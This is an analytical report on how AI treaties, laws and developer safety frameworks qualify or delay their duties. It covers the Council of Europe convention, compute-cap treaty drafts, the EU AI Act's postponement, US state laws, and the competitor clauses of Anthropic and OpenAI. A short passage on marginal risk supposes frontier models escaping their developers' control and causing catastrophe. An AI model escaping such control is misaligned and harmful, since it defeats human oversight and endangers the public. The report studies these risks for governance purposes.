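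According to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), which is not an authoritative interpretation, states have a "margin of flexibility" in how they give effect to the convention. A party can rely on its existing laws, and its measures can include guidance or industry agreements that support self-regulation. It also decides how to balance competing interests, taking into account its "national agenda" for AI. A government could try to cite international competition when it balances those interests, although the convention does not list a rival's conduct as a reason to do less.

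The Council of Europe's AI convention gives states the most leeway over private companies. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, it can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and can amend the declaration at any time. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treatment of public and private actors to the setting of the negotiations, which included non-European countries such as the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel.

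A party that chooses the second option must still address the risks, and it cannot use the option to escape its existing human rights obligations. But according to the explanatory report, voluntary measures may be enough, and the drafters expect these parties' approaches "to develop over time". This is progressive implementation without most of the controls that the UN committee read into the covenant. There is no minimum core, no rule against weakening the measures later and no date by which a party must do more. The main check is a report, due within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that.

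According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly wanted states to have less latitude and urged member states to recognise, when ratifying the convention, that it applies fully to private actors.

By late October 2026, three signatories had declared how they would deal with companies under the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway and the European Union chose to apply the principles and obligations to companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will do so through its AI Act, so postponing part of the Act also postpones the EU's chosen means of carrying out the treaty. The convention sets no separate date that would prevent this.

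The exclusions may matter more to frontier developers than any of these choices. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that trains a model and stores its weights before release might therefore fall outside most of the convention, even if the weights are worth stealing. The convention also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

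The convention does not bind anyone yet. It enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed four ratifications, at least three from members.

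### Short deadlines in the proposed AI treaties

Researchers and campaigners have drafted stricter treaties aimed at the most capable models. Most set thresholds for training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10^24 operations and regulation above 10^21. California's threshold for a frontier developer is 10^26, a hundred times the threshold for Miotti's proposed ban.

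*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommended a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a threshold only under audit. If a network of government AI safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would have to ensure its development paused.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and create an international agency to enforce the ban. The draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI describes its numbers as guesses that need further study.

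| Proposal | When the duties start | Help or allowances for weaker states | Who changes the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 60 days after the second ratification, or 30 days after a later state joins | No extra time, but a promise to negotiate ways of sharing AI's benefits | A yearly conference reviews them until a new agency can adjust them |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No dates | No extra time, but the review discusses regional institutes to help states that lack expertise | AI safety institutes |
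| MIRI | The training ban has no phase-in, and large groups of chips must move to declared sites within 120 days | No extra time, but contributions follow a scale based on the UN's, and richer states can fund training and support | The agency's head for 30 days, then its Executive Council |

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, none of the three drafts gives a class of states a later compliance date. One reason is the kind of harm their drafters fear. The If Anyone Builds It annotations compare the danger of a single superintelligent system, built by a state outside the treaty, to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, a ten-year exemption for even one capable state could defeat the treaty's purpose. A reader who expects AI to cause smaller harms that build up gradually has less reason to reject a grace period.

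A state with no frontier developers can also comply with a ban easily, by continuing not to train large models. Finding and inspecting chips takes more work, and MIRI would give much of it to the agency. The heaviest burden would fall on the states with the most data centres. Within 120 days they would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a monitored site. The draft has no procedure for a state that tries in good faith but misses the deadline, though the history of chemical weapons suggests that it needs one.

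The draft has a fallback like the one for nuclear plants. If inspectors cannot tell whether chips are being used for banned work, the chips must be switched off until inspectors can tell. Chip factories that the agency cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Unlike the nuclear convention, the draft does not let a state delay the shutdown for economic or social reasons.

Miotti's draft treaty would require the parties to prohibit even the possession of models above the threshold two months after the second ratification. At that point, they would only be negotiating in good faith to create the agency that checks compliance, and the draft sets no date for finishing those negotiations. States would at first have to rely on one another's reports and enforcement.

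Scholefield and colleagues order measures by how ready they are. They think governments could already require security and governance audits and make cloud companies identify their customers, but that tracking devices in chips and tests for dangerous capabilities need more research. Their treaty would also require cloud companies to report customers' use of computing power "to the best of their ability". That phrase is a resource qualifier, and the proposal does not specify who would judge whether a company had done its best.

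Another problem with the conditional treaty is that a government institute could end up deciding whether to pause its own country's leading developer. Institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries, so others would have to accept their results. The nuclear convention also relies on each state to judge itself, but a country with an unsafe reactor has less reason to fear that a rival will overtake it during a pause.

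Thresholds would change under all three proposals, mainly because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold would allow more capable AI every year. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would be difficult under Miotti's yearly conference. Miotti would let the agency lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level and superintelligent AI safely.

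MIRI's procedure is faster. The head of the agency could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would have 15 members and need ten for a quorum. If it could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide, so six votes could be enough. The agency could also propose raising a threshold through the same procedure. An exception for a particular use, such as medical technology, would need two-thirds of the council. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any change that weakens the ban would be safer.

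The drafts by Miotti and MIRI also let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording also used in nuclear arms treaties. Because each state judges this for itself, it might withdraw if a rival pulled ahead, and a rival's secret AI project could well qualify. The naval treaties of the 1930s offered a less drastic option, letting a party build more warships in response to a rival without leaving the treaty.

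Under Miotti's draft, a state that withdraws is free of its obligations after six months. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, during which the state must surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. If the state later tried to build superintelligent AI, the remaining parties could sabotage or attack the project as a last resort. These terms remove most of the advantage of leaving to join a race, but they may deter states from signing.

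## Which qualifiers and delays do current AI laws contain?

The AI treaties give states almost no extra time. AI laws passed by legislatures provide more relief, much of it in start dates, penalties and revenue thresholds, where it is easy to miss.

### What "technically feasible" excuses

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, such as hiring, or if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs safety approval under the laws in Annex I. Many companies that sell high-risk systems are not frontier developers, but the rules show how European lawmakers qualify a safety duty.

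The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The provider must then eliminate or reduce them through design "in as far as technically feasible". The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

This resource qualifier mentions technical feasibility but not cost, whereas the American workplace test covers both. The Commission's 2021 draft was stricter and would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Legal scholars disagree about whether the change allows a provider to weigh cost against safety. Those who think so note that the Act also aims to support innovation. However, the European Parliament proposed adding an explicit reasonableness test to this part of Article 9, and the final text does not include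 one, which makes it harder to argue that the Act implies one.

The requirement of acceptable risk is a fallback, much like the duty to close an unsafe reactor. A provider that cannot remove a danger through design may still have to keep the system off the market. But the Act does not define "acceptable", and the provider makes the first judgement because it runs the risk assessment. Another paragraph of Article 9 limits the article to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate. Read literally, this would exclude the risks that are hardest to fix, which are the ones that most need the fallback.

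The Act also makes some allowance for small companies. Under Article 17(2), as worded in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a provider's quality management should be proportionate to its size. Small companies can therefore keep simpler paperwork, but every provider must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires.

### A start date that depended on readiness

The Act's original timetable, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, introduced its duties in stages. The bans on certain uses of AI applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most other rules, including those for Annex III systems, were to follow on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. The European Commission defended this "progressive roll-out" as a way to learn from the early rules before applying the rest.

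By 2025 the preparations were late. Consultations revealed gaps in the technical standards and delays in appointing national authorities, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. Without such standards, each company must work out for itself what a phrase such as "technically feasible" requires.

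In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of this support. Once the Commission adopted a decision confirming that adequate measures, such as standards or guidelines, were available, the rules would apply to Annex III systems after six months and to Annex I products after twelve. If the decision came late or never came, the rules would apply from a long-stop date set for each group. The table shows how the proposal would have worked with invented decision dates.

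| Date of the Commission's decision | Rules apply to Annex III systems | Rules apply to Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 February 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (long-stop date) | 2 August 2028 (long-stop date) |
| Never | 2 December 2027 (long-stop date) | 2 August 2028 (long-stop date) |

The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dropped the readiness decision and kept the two latest possible start dates. The rules for Annex III systems will start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, and those for Annex I products will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

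The change removed a decision that companies and campaigners could have fought over. "Adequate measures" is a vague test, and the Commission would have been judging work it was partly responsible for. Companies also help write European standards, so those that wanted more time would have had a reason not to hurry. The date is now fixed, even if the standards are unfinished. Under the law, the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in due time, but the companies' duties do not depend on that.

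In return, the public gave up the chance of an earlier start. The Commission's proposal set long-stop dates, the latest dates on which the rules could begin, but allowed them to begin sooner. Parliament and the Council made those dates the fixed start for every company. A better clause might have kept them as a limit and let an independent body bring the rules forward once the standards were ready.

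A legislature can postpone a fixed start date. Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the state's legislature postponed it in August 2025.

### The case for and against the EU's delay

The European Commission argues that public bodies caused the problem, because companies did not control when the standards would be finished or when governments would appoint the authorities, and complying without either would have cost them more. The Commission estimated that its whole package, including the delay, would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs.

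In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a longer delay of two years, arguing that unclear rules were putting Europe's competitiveness at risk. The Commission also presented its proposal as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness. Foreign competition therefore helped to produce the delay, although the clause does not mention it. A legislature can respond to competition by postponing a deadline for everyone, without giving any company a right to more time.

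Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the package as a retreat from protections that the EU had already agreed. The Commission maintained that the package would not lower protection, because the same systems would have to meet the same requirements. The requirements do stay the same, but they will not yet protect someone whom a faulty hiring system rejects in early 2027. The Commission also did no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare. Its staff instead analysed the proposal's positive impacts, which is weak support for a delay of more than a year.

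The amendment also came late. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), only six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started. Companies that had prepared for August had already spent money that companies betting on a postponement had saved. Judge Leventhal had warned of this problem when he considered late relief for carmakers.

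The missing standards justify some delay, since a company cannot follow an unfinished standard, but they do not justify suspending all of Article 9. A provider can list the foreseeable risks of its own product before the standards are finished, and the EU could have kept that duty in force from August 2026 while postponing the rest. The EU attached no conditions to its delay comparable to those in the United States, where carmakers had to meet interim limits during their extra year and railways had to install equipment to qualify for their extension.

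The EU moved faster on harms it considered urgent. The same law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers of image, text and other generators already on sale also had to start marking their output as artificial by that date. The Commission had proposed giving them until February 2027, but Parliament and the Council cut the extra time from six months to four.

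### Systems already on sale

The postponement also lets more systems qualify for an exemption that may last indefinitely. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before they started, unless its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that selling one unit before the rules start is enough, and the provider can then keep selling the same model without new duties or certification. The cut-off was 2 August 2026 in the earlier wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, but it has now moved with the start dates.

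A company that launches a job applicant screening tool in November 2027 can sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. A rival that launches in January 2028 must meet them before selling its tool. The law delays the requirements by 16 months, but a tool released during those months could avoid them for its entire commercial life.

Software changes often, so many providers will probably lose the exemption before long. But the exemption gives them a reason to avoid significant changes, including ones that would make a system safer. The EU set a final compliance deadline, 2 August 2030, only for systems intended for public authorities.

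### Duties without fines for general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55, the part of the AI Act that matters most to frontier developers. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must assess and mitigate these risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

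That last duty is the closest European law comes to the invented duty to protect model weights. The word "adequate" softens it, since a provider need not stop every possible thief. "Adequate" most naturally means adequate to the risk, and the clause does not mention the provider's budget, so a poor developer should owe as much protection as a rich one with an equally dangerous model.

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. A developer that ignored Article 55 during that year broke the law, but the Commission could not fine it at the time. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* says is to give suppliers time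 to adapt them. Unlike the exemption for high-risk systems, this one has an end date for every provider, and developers will have replaced many of those models by then.

Developers can rely on the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55 until an official standard exists. The code gives them less protection than a standard would, because following the code does not create a presumption that they comply.

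The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, sets a "state of the art" standard for signatories, defined as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The duty therefore becomes stricter as the field improves. If one developer proves that a better safeguard works, the others will find it harder to defend an older one. The Omnibus applies a similar standard to its ban on intimate images. A provider's safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

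The code also relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer does not need independent outside evaluators for the risk in question. It is also excused from this duty if it searched early and found no one qualified. The code restricts which models can serve as the reference, so a developer cannot use a competitor's rushed new release. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's safety chapter appeared or have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works, which for a competitor's model means having access to its weights.

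For the first year, the Commission promised leniency to companies that signed the code but did not carry out all of it immediately. It said it would treat them as acting in good faith and help them comply, and would not accuse them of breaking their commitments. This promise let signatories implement the code progressively until August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. It also rewarded signing, since companies that did not sign received no such assurance.

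### California enforces the developer's own rules

The EU sets duties and then qualifies them, whereas California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but leaves most of the content to them. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

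The law sets no minimum for any of these. A developer must explain its cybersecurity but need not reach a particular level, such as RAND's SL3. It breaks the law if it falls short of its own promises, however ambitious, and probably complies if it promises little and delivers that. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, although publishing a weak one exposes them to criticism from customers, staff and the press.

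The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The statute does not require state approval, list acceptable reasons or forbid a weaker standard, so it contains no rule of non-regression. Suppose a developer's framework promises a safeguard before deployment, but the developer removes that promise on 1 March and launches its model on 2 March. The public might not see the change until the end of the month. A court could hold that the developer had to follow the published version until it published a replacement, but the text does not settle the point. Requiring developers to publish a weaker version 30 days before it takes effect would close this gap.

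SB 53 has a good-faith exception, but it covers only statements. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. A statement does not break these rules if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that fails to follow its framework is still in breach, even if it honestly believed it was complying.

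Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of that revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to stop such a company from breaking a promise if doing so lets it launch a valuable model earlier.

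The same amendments narrowed the duty to report incidents. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a government stole a frontier model and kept it for later use, the theft by itself would not meet that definition. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. These are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses.

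SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer cannot create this exemption alone, but it might obtain one by negotiating conflicting terms with a federal agency. The provision has no end date.

### Revenue as a measure of resources

The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 is a numerical resource qualifier. Its purpose is clear from the requirement that the Department of Technology recommend updates that keep the category aimed at "well-resourced" developers.

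A threshold is much easier to apply than "available resources". Nobody has to examine whether a company put safety first, and a company cannot escape the duty by overspending on chips. Counting affiliates also stops a large group from avoiding the duty by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

California's revenue test is a poor measure of what a frontier developer can afford. A new company could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model as dangerous as any on the market and sell nothing for a year, and it would not need a framework. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales pass $500 million mid-year has no duties under it until the following January. Companies below the threshold are also fully exempt from these duties, whereas a poor state under the Covenant must still take steps towards the goal. The EU's rule for small providers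 of high-risk systems is better designed because it reduces administrative work without lowering the required level of protection.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same $500 million threshold. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law instead follows California's approach and mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and keep to them. It is stricter than California's law on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*.

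Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which neither of the other states does. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits are required only from 2028, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This deferral is easy to defend because an auditor needs a framework to examine and a period of conduct to compare with it, and the developer's other duties apply in the meantime.

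The duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Is there a competitor trigger?

The table sorts the main forms of relief by the parts of a clause.

| Law or code | Qualifier or delay | Trigger | Who decides | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" | No technique exists | The provider, then the authorities | None, but the remaining risk must be acceptable |
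| EU high-risk rules | Later start | A date | The EU's legislature | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU high-risk systems already on sale | Exemption | A sale before the rules start, with no significant redesign since | The provider, then the authorities | 2 August 2030 for public authorities' systems, none for others |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Adequate" cybersecurity | None, as the standard applies from the start | The provider, then the Commission | None |
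| EU general-purpose models already on sale | Later compliance | Release before 2 August 2025 | The EU's legislature | 2 August 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Less outside evaluation | A model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model | The developer, then the Commission | None |
| California, SB 53 | No framework required | Revenue of $500 million or less | The legislature, through a fixed threshold | The year after revenue passes the threshold |
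| California, SB 53 | The developer can change its framework | Any reason, with a published justification | The developer | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | No framework required | Revenue below the threshold | The legislature, through a fixed threshold | None while revenue stays below it |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Later audits | A date | The legislature | 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No fines at first | The law's first year or longer | The government | January 2027 at the earliest |

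None of these laws expressly suspends a developer's duty because a competitor has moved faster or dropped a safeguard.

California's SB 53 excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that a model gives if the public can already get it in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This is a test of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. A developer can use the exclusion to argue that its model only repeats what is in a textbook, but not that a competitor's model already gives the same dangerous instructions. Without the words "other than a foundation model", each careless release could have lowered the standard for the next.

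SB 53 does not stop a developer from including a competitor trigger in its framework, which would let it relax a safeguard if a rival deploys without one. A developer that relaxed the safeguard on those terms would be complying with its framework, and California would be enforcing a rule that included the exception.

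## What have developers said they will do if a competitor moves faster?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each reserved some freedom in their safety frameworks to relax their safeguards if a rival is careless. Anthropic has also promised stricter safeguards when it leads the field or when its rivals are careful too. Anthropic's terms on competitors have changed the most. In 2023 they covered only emergencies, but since February 2026 they have determined how much Anthropic promises about its most capable models.

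### From an emergency exception to the main rule

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes filters, access controls and security measures for models that could help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models outgrow its safeguards, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

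Anthropic allowed one exception based on the conduct of others, which Williams and Freund quote in their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. The exception would not have covered a rival that was merely ahead or somewhat less careful.

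The second version, in October 2024, set much looser conditions for lowering safeguards. Anthropic could lower its own if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protection. The other developer did not have to be a bad actor. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to reduce the risk, which is a weaker protection than a safeguard but would have been hard to do in secret.

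Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to have whatever its rivals do from those Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. ASL-3 protections are in the first group. Security at RAND's SL4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states, is only in the second. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to meet anything like the hypothetical duty to secure model weights against states unless its rivals do the same or it has a clear lead.

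Williams and Freund call this a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. It now starts from a less strict position and adds safeguards if rivals are strict or if Anthropic is ahead of them. The table applies both versions to a future model above the highest thresholds.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Under the 2024 policy | Since version 3.0 |
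|---|---|---|
| One of them has a similar model without equivalent safeguards | Strict safeguards, which Anthropic may lower | Anthropic's own plan only |
| All those with similar models have strong safeguards | Strict safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as theirs |
| None of them will have a similar model soon | Strict safeguards | Strict safeguards |
| It cannot tell | Strict safeguards | Anthropic's own plan, unless it judges otherwise |

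The first row has changed less than the headlines suggested, because the 2024 exception already released Anthropic from the strict safeguards in a race with a careless rival. The last row has changed more, because the strict safeguards used to stay in place when Anthropic was unsure about its rivals, and now they usually don't. Anthropic says it will use its best judgement when it lacks the information to tell which scenario it is in.

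### The argument from marginal risk

Anthropic's main reason is that society is exposed to the total risk from all developers. Anthropic says its old policy aimed to make the risk from its own models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It also argues that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research.

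This is an argument about marginal risk, which is the difference between two probabilities:

marginal risk = chance of harm with the model − chance of harm without it.

Suppose a rival has released a model without safeguards that helps amateurs make a dangerous pathogen, and that this creates a 2% chance of a serious attack each year (the figures here are invented). A second, equally capable model without safeguards might raise the chance only to 2.2%, since most people who wanted such help could already get it. Perfect safeguards on the second model would then remove only this marginal risk of 0.2 percentage points, though the model would have created a 2% risk if it had been the only one.

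Now suppose five developers have unguarded models of this kind, and each one after the first has added 0.2 points, bringing the total risk to 2.8%. Any of the five can truthfully say that guarding its own model would lower the risk by only 0.2 points, yet if all five did so, the risk would disappear. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. A marginal-risk test describes the problem accurately, but a developer that acts on the test helps prolong the problem.

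The test is also weaker for some dangers than for others. A rival's conduct reduces the added risk of misuse much more than the added risk of a model acting dangerously by itself. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control and causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is 1.99%, so the second model adds 0.99 points, almost its whole risk, even if the first developer was careless.

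Anthropic sets some conditions on its own use of the marginal risk argument. It must acknowledge publicly when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the existing risk. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk to go ahead while the industry's risk is high, its regular Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe the benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, it needs approval only from the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer.

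### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic sets out its competitor terms in Appendix A of the policy. The table follows version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Scenario | What the evidence must show | What Anthropic promises | When the promise lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
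| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can | No stated end, but a single careless competitor takes Anthropic out of the scenario |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that it is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | No stated end |

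The standards of proof favour Anthropic in the first scenario. The promise binds it only when there is clear evidence of a lead, but ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that the lead is significant. A drafter who wanted the promise to last would require equally clear evidence to end it.

Neither of the first two scenarios covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says this is the situation it is preparing for, and it promises only to follow its own plan there. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to do more, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of changes, and the appendix now commits it to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The company has since postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 as a precaution, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

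Anthropic's own plan contains something close to a non-regression rule. The company promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as they are now. It also makes a weaker promise to "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious merely because it cannot meet them. Neither promise depends on what competitors do.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

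The first two scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research.

The second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, defined as two years' progress in one. This is a steeper requirement than it sounds because yearly gains multiply. Suppose developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years' progress in one would then be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not meet the test unless the rate of progress also doubled.

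Version 3.4 narrowed the test further. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met if AI tools sped up progress while other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. A model could therefore do a great deal of Anthropic's research without the first two scenarios applying.

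On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one was about a single model and the later one about where the research is heading.

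The competitor terms may therefore matter soon. The first promise applies if Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, which the prospectus suggests it might, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close. That evidence would be hard to find, because OpenAI had announced a model with dangerous new capabilities only two months earlier. The second scenario would require strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor close to such a model. If Anthropic cannot establish either scenario, the most important threshold in its policy will create no duty to delay.

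Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's own plan still requires it to pursue ambitious research into security, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and assess its models for dangerous tendencies. At least one outside reviewer must also examine its Risk Reports. These duties make the risk more visible, but none sets a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop.

### OpenAI's four conditions

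OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified them. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

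The competitor trigger is in a short section headed "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

- it must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this;
- it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
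- it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which a forecast could trigger. A rumour about a rival's next model would not satisfy OpenAI's first condition. The public acknowledgement would let critics challenge the decision, but only after OpenAI had made it. Inside the company, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

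The fourth condition requires little of OpenAI if a rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would be more protective. Most of the protection then comes from the second condition, a marginal-risk test that OpenAI applies to itself. For example, if safeguards were scored out of ten and a rival with a score of two released a dangerous model, OpenAI could drop from eight to three as long as it judged that the overall risk would barely change. A third developer with the same clause could then treat OpenAI as the rival with weak safeguards and drop to four.

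OpenAI does not let competitors influence its earlier decision about whether a model is dangerous. It measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new release cannot make OpenAI's model look harmless by comparison. Anthropic does something similar for novel weapons, comparing its model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Under both frameworks, rivals can affect how a company responds to a danger more easily than whether it recognises one. Separating the two decisions is sensible because it at least leaves a public record of the danger.

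OpenAI does not appear to have used its competitor clause, and it slowed development in its most serious case so far. In August 2026, it thought that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the related research was to remain paused until it met a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and needed stronger safeguards.

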